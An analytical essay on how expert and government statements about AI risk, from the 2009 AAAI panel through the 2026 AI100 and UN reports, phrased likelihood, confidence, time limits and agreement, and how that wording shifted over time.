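# How expert consensus statements on AI risk were worded and revised, 2009 to 2026

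## Expert statements on AI risk since 2009 and the parts of a risk finding

An expert consensus statement on AI risk is a text about the dangers of artificial intelligence that a group of specialists issues in its own name. Some of these dangers already cause harm, such as fraud using AI-generated text and images. Others are mostly in the future, such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Ministers, journalists and company boards rarely have the training to assess the research themselves, so they rely on these statements to learn what the field believes.

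In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, reported on the long-term future of the field in a paper of a few pages. By 2026 governments were receiving assessments of more than 150 pages. These texts contain findings, which are sentences or paragraphs in which the experts state what is true or likely about a risk, and whether a finding can be checked later depends on its wording.

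### Three forms of statement

A panel report comes from a small group chosen by a learned society or a university. Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned the 2009 study and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's page for the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including both chairs. Only the chairs signed the published text, speaking for the other 23. In that text, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) called it an interim report and noted that the panel had not yet issued its final one.

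Horvitz came to think that the panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed a century-long programme. Stanford University accepted the idea in 2014, and it became the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. A standing committee frames the questions and recruits a new study panel every five years to answer them. Reports came out in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The third panel had 12 members under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Smith (2026) explains in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel answers 12 standing questions and compares developments with its predecessors' assessments. This makes the series especially useful for tracking how expert opinion changed.

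The organiser of a signed letter settles a short text first and then looks for signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published one in January 2015 on research priorities, another in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and a third in October 2025 on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Signatories can only endorse the whole text, so the list doesn't distinguish someone who doubts half of it from someone who would have gone much further. Lists often stay open for months, so the number of names depends on when they are counted.

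Governments back the third form, the mandated assessment, but do not write it. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared evidence base, and the *International AI Safety Report* is the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for it, but according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any individual writer.

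The other mandated assessment comes from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and gave it the task of reporting every year. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and the next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and decided the report's content themselves (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

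Commentators often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but only the IPCC has governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits that step with winning political support from 195 governments. It lists delay as a drawback, along with the chance that governments shape what the summary stresses or softens. Governments have no such vote on either AI assessment, so any vague wording comes from the scientists. But any minister can disown the text, because no minister has approved it.

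| Date | Statement and issuing body | Authors or signatories | Form | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Interim report of the AAAI panel (Horvitz and Selman) | 25 participants, 2 of them authors | Panel report | The two chairs |
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities, Future of Life Institute | Thousands | Signed letter | The organiser |
| 2016, 2021, November 2026 | AI100 reports, Stanford University | 12 panel members in 2026 | Panel report | The study panel, led by its chair |
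| March 2023 | Letter asking for a pause, Future of Life Institute | Tens of thousands | Signed letter | The organiser |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety | Hundreds at release | Signed letter | The organiser |
| January 2025, February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues for 2026) | Over 100 experts in 2026 | Mandated assessment | The chair and the writing team |
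| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Over 100,000 | Signed letter | The organiser |
| July 2026 | Preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members | Mandated assessment | The panel |

The same people appear in several rows, so the rows should not be read as separate polls of the profession. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and also advised on the 2026 international report. Sheila McIlraith took part in the 2009 study and now chairs the AI100 standing committee. When AAAI (2025) convened another presidential panel, at least seven of the 2009 participants joined it, including Horvitz and Selman. Agreement between two statements may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. But the overlap helps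 explain changes in wording between statements, since some of them must come from people revising their own opinions or habits of writing.

### The six parts of a finding

A complete finding about a future risk has six parts: the outcome, the systems it covers, the likelihood, the time limit, the confidence, and who agrees. This invented sentence contains them all:

> Eighteen of the panel's twenty members estimate a 20 per cent chance that a cyberattack run by general-purpose AI agents will cut off electricity to at least a million people for a full day before 2031. They have low confidence in this estimate because few realistic tests exist.

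The outcome is a blackout of a stated size and length. The systems are agents built on general-purpose AI. Agents are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and general-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks or adapt to them. An attack by human hackers who used a chatbot to edit their emails would not count. The likelihood is 20 per cent and the time limit is the end of 2030. The panel states low confidence and gives its reason, and two of its twenty members dissent.

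Now take out the last four parts, the likelihood, the time limit, the confidence and the agreement:

> A cyberattack run by general-purpose AI agents could cut off electricity to a million people or more for a full day.

Many readers would find the second sentence more alarming than the first, and it is easier to quote, but no outcome could count against it. If no such blackout has happened by 2031, or even by 2050, the sentence will not have been proved false, because it has no date and uses the word "could". If the blackout does happen, the panel can point to its warning, even if its members privately put the chance at one in a thousand. The reader also cannot tell whether all twenty members held the view or only eleven, or whether they had looked at test results or only discussed the matter.

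The first sentence is a resolvable claim, one clear enough that later observers can agree on whether it came true. In January 2031 they could check each large blackout on record against the description. They might still disagree about a case in which people and agents shared the work, because "run by" could be read to include or exclude it. Good wording keeps such disagreements few but cannot prevent them all.

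The shortened sentence still specified an outcome and the systems involved, but real findings often specify less. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of a gap that "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" in a sentence that gave no probability, date or size for the catastrophe. Without a stated size, observers who had every fact could still disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened.

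### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

People easily confuse likelihood with confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Experts express it in numbers or in words such as "unlikely", and some bodies tie those words to fixed numerical ranges. Confidence is how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a judgement of likelihood.

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. For example, one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, while a second coin has never been examined and may be fair, bent or double-headed. A sensible person would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent for both coins, but would have high confidence in that estimate only for the tested coin. Confidence is low for the second coin because the estimate rests only on having no reason to favour either side.

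The difference shows if each coin now comes up heads ten times in a row. If every possible bias of a coin was equally probable before any tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next toss as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. For the tested coin this is 511/1,012, or 50.5 per cent, which is hardly different from before. For the stranger's coin it is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

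Two risk estimates can give the same probability but warrant different levels of confidence. One panel may put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent after studying decades of accident records, while another may reach the same figure after an afternoon's discussion. The second estimate might reasonably change to 30 per cent within a year, so a government using it should expect revisions and might sensibly pay for better evidence before acting. Low confidence does not mean low likelihood. If a panel calls a danger improbable without stating its confidence, readers cannot tell whether that judgement rests on evidence.

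Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Judging it takes many findings. If the blackout in the invented sentence occurs, that does not show the 20 per cent estimate was wrong, since events with a one-in-five chance happen one time in five. Suppose a panel attaches 20 per cent to 50 unrelated outcomes. About ten should come true, and anything from seven to thirteen would be unremarkable. If 25 do, the panel has underestimated the risks, and if only one does, it has overestimated them. Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving every outcome the same average rate, which does not show which dangers to worry about. A panel that publishes no probabilities cannot be tested for calibration.

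### Why experts hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. In a finding, "may" makes the likelihood less definite, "in the near future" the time limit, and "some experts" the extent of agreement. Hedging is not a fault in itself, since observers can still hold a panel to a cautious phrase such as "about 20 per cent".

Often nobody, including the experts, knows enough about AI risk to justify dropping every "may" from a statement. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The 2026 AI100 panel warned, in a line that Constantin quotes, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

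Groups also need wording that all their members can accept, which favours weak claims. A member who puts the chance of a disaster at 2 per cent and a member who puts it at 60 per cent can both sign "could happen", but neither would sign the other's number. The more the members disagree, the vaguer a statement has to be for all of them to sign it. A panel can reduce this problem by not requiring full agreement. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, describes a "majority consensus" and the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. In 2026 the UN scientific panel reused the second phrase, including "unilateral", which was presumably meant to be "unanimous", and changed "majority" to "broad" in the first. Such wording lets a report make stronger claims than some members would defend, but it does not show which claims those are or how many members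 withheld their agreement.

Fear of being wrong in public may also discourage panels from being specific. A panel that gives a number and a date can be proved wrong, a risk it avoids by writing "may". Velasco and colleagues observe that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open discussion of risks. Their claim concerns science policy in general and rests on one article from 2000 in an ecology journal, so it is weak evidence about AI panels. The incentive is still plausible, and it applies to reassurance as much as to alarm, because experts can lose face by predicting a disaster that never comes or by promising safety before one that does.

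Readers can't tell from the word "may" in a published statement why the panel chose it. A panel could find out by asking its members for private estimates before drafting begins. Estimates that were far apart would suggest disagreement, while wide ranges from each member would suggest ignorance. If the estimates were narrow and close together but the panel still published "may", the most likely remaining explanation would be caution about reputation.

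## The 2009 AAAI panel and the finding of low likelihood

Horvitz set up the AAAI panel in 2008, partly in response to predictions from outside the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had popularised the "singularity", a future moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (*The New York Times*, 2009), Horvitz thought AI researchers would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment". AAAI's web page for Horvitz and Selman's panel lists what the members had to consider, including "the nature and timing of potential AI successes" and the worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

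### From telephone calls to an interim report

The 25 members worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of progress and the control of AI systems, Milind Tambe's covered nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. Campbell (2009) reported in *Smart machines*, an article for *New Scientist*, that the members began with telephone conferences in mid-2008. After months of calls and emails, they met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, for the weekend of 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's caption to a photograph of the attendees lists 19 names, so as many as six members may have missed the meeting.

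Horvitz and Selman hoped to produce something as crisp and digestible as the report biologists wrote after meeting at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. They drew their panel mostly from AI research. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody had attended from machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally. Grosz and Stone (2018), who had both been panellists, later explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the membership was narrow because Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection".

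The chairs and six panellists presented highlights on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the session as one hour long. The New York Times expected a report later that year. The chairs' interim report came out in August, but almost certainly no final report followed. When a book reprinted Horvitz and Selman's text in 2012, its abstract still described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page offered only the interim report and the conference slides. When Horvitz (2024) looked back on the panel in *A Moment in Time for AI*, he cited that page and no later document. The interim report, which the chairs described as covering only "several findings", has therefore been used as the record of the whole panel's judgement.

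### The reassuring passage, phrase by phrase

Horvitz and Selman begin by attributing the worry to "lay people", science fiction and futurists, who in the subgroup's view dwell on radical outcomes and overlook more ordinary problems. They also treat catastrophe and utopia as two versions of the same popular excitement. None of this helps a reader judge how likely either outcome is. The attribution is also incomplete. AAAI's page mentions the statistician I. J. Good in connection with the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, but the chairs never name him in their report.

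The panel's report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". A member could doubt one of these and not another, since people might lose control of a system that never improves itself. The word "coming" is ambiguous too, because someone who expects a singularity in 2150 might be sceptical of a "coming" one. "Overall" leaves unclear how many members disagreed.

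The chairs first mention a likelihood a few sentences later, when they report the group's suggestion to tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and share the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Scepticism can mean only being unconvinced, but here the chairs call the outcomes unlikely and describe scientists in the field, not only the panel, as comfortable. "Low" could mean one in a million or one in ten, over five years or five hundred. The chairs treat the low likelihood as settled and recommend sharing the rationale, but they do not give it.

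The chairs come closest to giving a reason for this finding in a later comparison with 1975, when biologists had just learned to modify genes and had halted some of their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing. That is decent evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the next several decades, over which the chairs expected "numerous innovations". They also noted that companies were putting AI into real applications faster than before, and that toolkits were bringing sophisticated methods to developers outside research.

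### A likelihood for something undefined

Shortly before the outreach proposal, the chairs record that some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its varieties. These panellists expected the research to improve understanding of how likely such events were. Two sentences later, the chairs refer to the low likelihood as if that research had already been done.

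We can estimate the probability of a loosely defined event only within limits, because the estimate depends on the definition. Suppose one reader takes "intelligence explosion" to mean a machine that goes from human level to far beyond it in a week by redesigning itself without help. Another takes it to mean AI systems doing most of the work of designing their successors, at any speed. Every case of the first is also a case of the second, so the second must be at least as probable. A panellist might reasonably have given the first a 1 per cent chance before 2050 and the second 40 per cent, in which case "low likelihood" would be accurate only under the first definition.

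"Low likelihood" is justified only if the chance of an intelligence explosion is low even under the broadest meaning a reader could reasonably give the term, and the panel had not yet worked out the possible meanings. "Overall skepticism" suited that state of knowledge, since people can reasonably withhold belief from a vague claim. With "low likelihood", the panel claimed more than it could support, given what it said it didn't know. Anyone who called an intelligence explosion likely in 2009 without defining it had the same problem.

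### What panellists said in July, and the passage on malware

A month before the interim report, panellists had been more precise in public. Campbell reports that they all thought human-level AI was possible in principle, and estimated that it would take anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years to arrive. Most of them doubted that machines would start a runaway chain of self-improvement in the foreseeable future, because no project at the time could lead to systems able to improve themselves. Tom Dietterich, a panellist from Oregon State University, said that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task.

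Some of these phrases may be Campbell's own, but the account includes a rough headcount, a vague time limit and a reason, all missing from the August text. The most serious omission is the range of dates, because at least one panellist seems to have thought human-level AI possible by about 2029. Human-level AI need not escape human control, but a minister who read about "low likelihood" would have wanted to know that a panellist thought it could arrive that soon.

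The interim report also contains a better passage, on criminals and hostile governments that might use AI. The chairs write, "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred". They then imagine malware that gathers information about a person through many channels, reasons about it over a long period and takes costly action in secret. They recommend research on security, cryptography and detecting intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Panellists had been blunter in July. Campbell writes that most researchers thought they could build a virus that impersonates a smartphone's owner, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said of organised crime, "If we could do it, they could".

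| Part of a finding | Intelligence explosion and loss of control, August report (Horvitz and Selman) | Intelligence explosion, panellists in July (Campbell) | Malware, August report (Horvitz and Selman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Radical outcomes", not defined | A runaway chain of machines building better machines | Secret, costly actions against people and organisations |
| Systems | "Intelligent systems" | Systems able to improve themselves | Malware, viruses and worms that learn and reason |
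| Likelihood | "Low" | Doubtful | None given |
| Time limit | None | "Foreseeable future" | None |
| Grounds or confidence | "Overall comfort", no reasons | No current project leads there | No known case so far, but easy to imagine |
| Who agrees | "Overall" | Most members | "A shared sense" |

The malware passage also gives no probability or date, but it is still useful because its advice depends little on the probability. Research on defences is worth funding whether the chance of such malware is 5 per cent or 50, but reassurance misleads people unless the chance really is low. Neither danger had materialised by 2009. The panel saw this as a reason to start work early on malware defences. On loss of control, it asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave, but told the public there was little to worry about.

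### Early critics and a dissenting subgroup chair

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, did not share the "overall comfort". In *The Singularity*, a blog post published shortly before the interim report, Fortnow (2009) recounts a conversation with McAllester about machines overtaking people. McAllester would not commit to a date but said it could happen in the next couple of decades and definitely would happen eventually. McAllester thought the decisive step would be an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats. Fortnow thought it would never happen.

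Members of an online forum later looked for the rationale that the panel had proposed to share but could not find one, so one of them emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction within a few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about. His reply is good evidence that the chairs had not invented the agreement. It also shows that the dissenters covered by the word "overall" included McAllester himself, who had led the discussion of the subject.

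Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quoted the "low likelihood" sentence as an example of experts soothing the public. He conceded that the panel might be right about loss of control, which was not his main fear. He expected intelligent machines to serve some people at the expense of others, through mass unemployment and robot armies loyal to dictators. Like the panel, he gave no numerical probability, but he predicted that machines much more intelligent than people would "likely" exist within the lifetime of children already born.

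The 2012 reprint came with two comments. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the disappointment of researchers who had waited too long for a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, mentioned "deep machine learning" as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the idea of the singularity, was much milder and mostly picked out points of agreement, such as the value of better collaboration between people and machines.

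### What panellists said and signed later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled the panel's mood as "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside AI, and the panellists had found them "too alarmist". This suggests that attributing the warnings to lay people and futurists had influenced the panel's judgement. Selman reported that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Earlier methods for planning and reasoning had assumed a supply of perceptual input, which machines could now provide. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted it.

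The findings Grosz recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for the 2015 IJCAI conference, included two that are not in the interim report. These were "technical surprises" such as deep learning, and "differences of opinion" among AI researchers about loss of control. Hindsight may have shaped the first, since deep learning had clearly succeeded by the time Grosz wrote the slides, six years after the panel. The second is consistent with what McAllester was saying in 2009.

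Horvitz moved more slowly than Selman. In *Reflections and Framing*, the founding memo for AI100, Horvitz (2014) turned the finding into questions. He asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" and, if so, by what paths and what research would help. But he also wrote that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted". In January 2015 he was firmer. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said of losing control, in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. His reason was that people would be very proactive in how they put AI to use. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction".

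In 2023 several panellists signed warnings about AI. Selman signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Both chairs and at least three other panellists, including McAllester, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerns extinction. Both chairs were also among the seven panellists who signed a letter that year from 19 past and present leaders of AAAI. Its tone is much closer to that of the 2009 panel. It presents a "balanced perspective", describes many benefits, and lists risks such as errors and bias, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

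The signatures do not prove that anyone had come to think extinction more likely, since a person can think it improbable and still want governments to prepare for it, as they do for rare pandemics. But "overall comfort" no longer describes these panellists. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists catastrophic outcomes among its ten priorities, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems", and calls for laws to keep powerful systems out of use unless they meet standards of due diligence. Its four authors include Stone and Sheila McIlraith, both panellists in 2009. However, only a minority of the 25 panellists spoke up later, and those who had not changed their minds had less reason to do so.

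### The case for the panel

The panel had good grounds for doubt on the evidence available in 2009. Researchers had hoped for human-level machines for half a century and had not built one. Their programs did narrow jobs, and their robots could barely see. Selman (2024), in *The State of AI*, dates the deep learning revolution to around 2012, three years after the interim report. Excessive alarm also had a downside. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before the sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. The panel still asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, on machines that can explain their reasoning and on passing control smoothly between machines and people, all of which would be useful if the sceptics turned out to be wrong.

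These grounds support a narrower claim than the one the chairs published. With what panellists had told the conference in July, and with ten years in place of "the foreseeable future", they could have written this:

Most members of the 2009 AAAI panel doubted that AI systems would begin a runaway process of self-improvement in the next ten years, because they saw no current project that could lead to systems able to improve themselves. All of them thought human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years.

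In 2019, anyone could have checked the forecast in the first sentence. Governments reading the second in 2009 would have learned how much the experts disagreed.

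## Time limits in the AI100 reports and government reviews, 2016 to 2026

The same estimate can reassure or alarm, depending on the time limit. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens is about 10 per cent within five years, 26 per cent within 15 years and 45 per cent within 30 years. Two panels that agreed on these figures could still describe the risk differently. One looking a year ahead could truthfully write that the disaster was not imminent, while one looking 30 years ahead would have to call it almost as likely as not.

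The yearly chance of harm from AI is unlikely to stay constant, because the systems change. If a danger depends on machines that nobody has built yet, its chance may be close to zero this year but high in ten years. The phrase "not an imminent threat" would then be accurate even though the threat is real. A hurried reader may overlook the word "imminent" and remember only that the experts found no threat.

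How soon a government should act on a danger also depends on how long it needs to prepare. If it takes ten years to pass laws, agree treaties and train inspectors, the government needs to start now on a danger ten years away, and an assurance that nothing will happen in the next two years is little help.

### The 2016 panel on threats to humankind

Peter Stone chaired the first AI100 panel, which had 17 members. The standing committee asked them to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, so the panel dealt mainly with subjects such as transport, health care and schooling. Grosz and Stone explain that the report covers eight areas where AI was already starting to affect urban life, and that the panel hoped to start conversations about how society might shape the technology.

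In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that they "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" did not exist and were not "likely to be developed in the near future".

This wording is better than the "low likelihood" of 2009 because the panel named a kind of machine, said that nobody had built one, limited its forecast to a period, though a vague one, and spoke only for itself. But the opening words, "no cause for concern", are easy to remember without the rest of the sentence. The panel also assumed that a threat to humankind would come from machines with goals of their own, which leaves out the threat from people who use AI to make a weapon.

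Elsewhere in the report, Stone and colleagues dropped the time limit, writing that there was no race of superhuman robots on the horizon "or probably even possible". A claim about what is possible covers all of the future, so it needs far more support than a claim about the next few years. The panel was contrasting AI with the movies, so it may have meant only film robots. But a reader of both passages could reasonably conclude that the panel was unconcerned about the long run as well as the short run.

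### "Imminent", "near future" and "foreseeable"

"Imminent" usually means about to happen. For a storm or an attack, that means within hours or days. For a technology, it might mean within a year or two, but hardly ten. Almost any expert in 2016 could have agreed that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind, including those who were very worried about 2040. The finding therefore didn't show which experts were worried about AI.

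"Near future" is longer, but how much longer is unclear. Right after using the phrase, Stone and colleagues discussed the useful applications they expected "between now and 2030, the period this report considers". "Near future" could mean the same 14 years, or it could mean only three or four, since the panel could have written 2030 if it had meant that. The forecast period is still running in December 2026 under the first reading but ended years ago under the second.

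The panel was equally vague about timing when it was optimistic, predicting that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace". A critic who objects to "near future" in a reassuring forecast should also object to "soon" here.

In 2009 most AAAI panellists doubted that runaway self-improvement would start in the foreseeable future. The length of that period depends on how far ahead the speaker can predict. If nobody can predict AI more than two years ahead, an event "not in the foreseeable future" might still happen in the third year. The less the experts know, the less time the phrase covers, though it sounds like a long time. A panel that uses it should state how far ahead it believes it can predict.

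### The National Science and Technology Council

One month after the AI100 report, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The committee wrote that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, "will not be achieved for at least decades".

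That is the easiest time limit to check in any of these texts. "Decades" is plural, so it means at least 20 years. If general AI by the committee's definition arrives before October 2036, the forecast will have been wrong.

The committee attributed this view to "the private-sector expert community" and said that it concurred. It had drawn on public workshops and written responses to a request for information, and had not polled that community. These methods are useful for collecting opinions, but they don't reliably show how common each one is, because participants choose whether to take part.

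The committee's own text also shows a wider spread of opinion than the word "consensus" suggests. In a footnote, it gave the range of expert opinion on the arrival of general AI as 2030 to centuries away. The near end of that range was only 14 years off. Later in the report, it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Those researchers could hardly rule out its arrival before 2036.

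Another survey, taken in the same year, had a similar result. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine. "At least decades" fairly describes the 50 per cent date but leaves out the 10 per cent chance of arrival by about 2025, which matters more to a government that has to prepare. The survey appeared too late for the NSTC to use it.

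The committee's second argument did not depend on dates. It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligent AI were justified. Dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety would build the capacity to deal with later ones. This argument holds for research on reliability, as it did for the 2009 panel's advice on malware. It is weaker for measures that take years to put in place, such as treaties, secure data centres and a trained inspectorate. A government would have reason to start on these if it expected general AI in 15 years, but could leave them to its successors if it expected general AI in 80.

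The committee prepared for the possibility that the forecast of "at least decades" was wrong. It recommended that a subcommittee monitor progress in AI, report regularly to senior officials, and update a list of milestones as expert opinion changed.

### The JASON study

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. In January 2017 it completed a study for the Department of Defense, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. In the summary, the group wrote that "to most computer scientists" the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed".

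JASON's members come largely from physics and other sciences, so they were reporting the opinion of a profession that most of them did not belong to. The sentence gives no count of computer scientists. The word "uninformed", like the 2009 panel's remarks on "lay people", is a judgement about the people who worry rather than about the danger.

JASON's reason was that the fears came from predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small research area that was more visible than successful. It said the rapid progress was in systems built for particular tasks, and it saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. It advised the department to keep its AGI spending modest.

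The advice may have been sound for a budget, but as a forecast it assumed that any general systems would come from the people who called their work AGI. They came from mainstream AI research instead. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Michael Wooldridge, chair of the 2026 AI100 panel, said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. Developers built those tools with deep learning, the technique behind the progress that JASON had contrasted with AGI.

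The three reassurances of 2016 and 2017 appeared within five months of one another and were not fully independent. JASON defined AGI partly by the ability to sustain "long-term goals and intent", wording that closely follows the AI100 panel's. All three groups were also looking at the same evidence, a field with impressive narrow systems and no general ones.

### 2021: a danger without a date

Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the second AI100 panel, which reported in September 2021 and was the first to answer the 12 standing questions. Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers the study, quoted Stone as saying that "AI insiders" had written the report, meaning people whose main work is creating AI algorithms or studying their influence on society. Stone meant this as a recommendation. It also means that the AI100 reports offer the consensus of a chosen group of specialists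 from AI and neighbouring fields.

One of the standing questions is "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" The word "pressing" works as a time limit without giving a date. A large danger 15 years away may be important but not pressing, so a panel that answers the question as asked has reason to give it less space.

In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) gave loss of control a sentence near the start of their answer. They wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more embedded in the systems society depends on, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". They mentioned research on building AI that relies less on explicit objectives, which are easy to specify wrongly. They then pointed to machines that can spy and kill at scale, before turning to "subtler dangers at present".

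The panel spent most of its answer on these present dangers, explaining each with examples. It began with "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI is a cure for everything when it is only a tool. It then covered statistical predictions in courts and policing, disinformation that weakens democracy, and discrimination and error in medicine. Stanford HAI's news summary, *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, also emphasized everyday applications and abuse that was already happening.

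Littman and colleagues discussed long-term risk and present harm without ranking them, and gave far more space to present harm. But their answer contains nothing like the 2016 report's "no cause for concern". They treated loss of control as a concern that grows as AI becomes more capable, whereas the 2016 report had framed it in terms of time.

A condition of that kind can be more useful than a date. With help, a minister can find out whether systems have become more capable, but not whether the near future has ended. The condition needs a threshold for "too capable", such as a task or a test result, and the panel's 2021 sentence doesn't give one. The sentence will be true at every level of capability, so no one can use it to decide when to act.

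### 2026: risks "now emerging"

The third panel's report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. One of the 12 takeaways Smith lists reads, in part, "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Some earlier contributors to AI100 had seen them that way. As late as 2018, Grosz and Stone placed a general-purpose AI capability in science fiction.

The sentence is a striking revision, but it gives little information about any single danger. None of the takeaways mentions extinction or loss of control by name, and "emerging" could describe a risk that has already killed people or one that has appeared in a laboratory test. The takeaway on cybersecurity is more specific about the field but vaguer about the likelihood. It describes cybersecurity as a major area of risk from the abuse of AI, and as a "possible area" in which powerful systems "might" cause real-world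 harms, which is one hedge more than it needs. The panel had good evidence for calling cybersecurity a major area of risk. Constantin reports that it noted AI systems had already found serious security flaws in code.

The panel found that military AI had moved from a hypothetical subject to "a transformative force in active conflicts". This finding needs no time limit because it describes something that has already happened.

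The panel judged that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power, had driven the main advances since 2021 and was now running into limits. New high-quality data is scarce, and computing for the largest models costs too much. The panel's last takeaway is that if the current pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because many readers will take the first as a forecast that progress will slow.

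The statements are consistent if developers find other ways to advance AI. The panel expects them to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and inference-time compute, which means giving a model more computation while it works on an answer. A limit on scaling therefore need not slow AI progress overall. But the panel gave no date or size for that limit, and no probability that developers will find other routes. Readers can therefore find support for either faster or slower progress before 2031.

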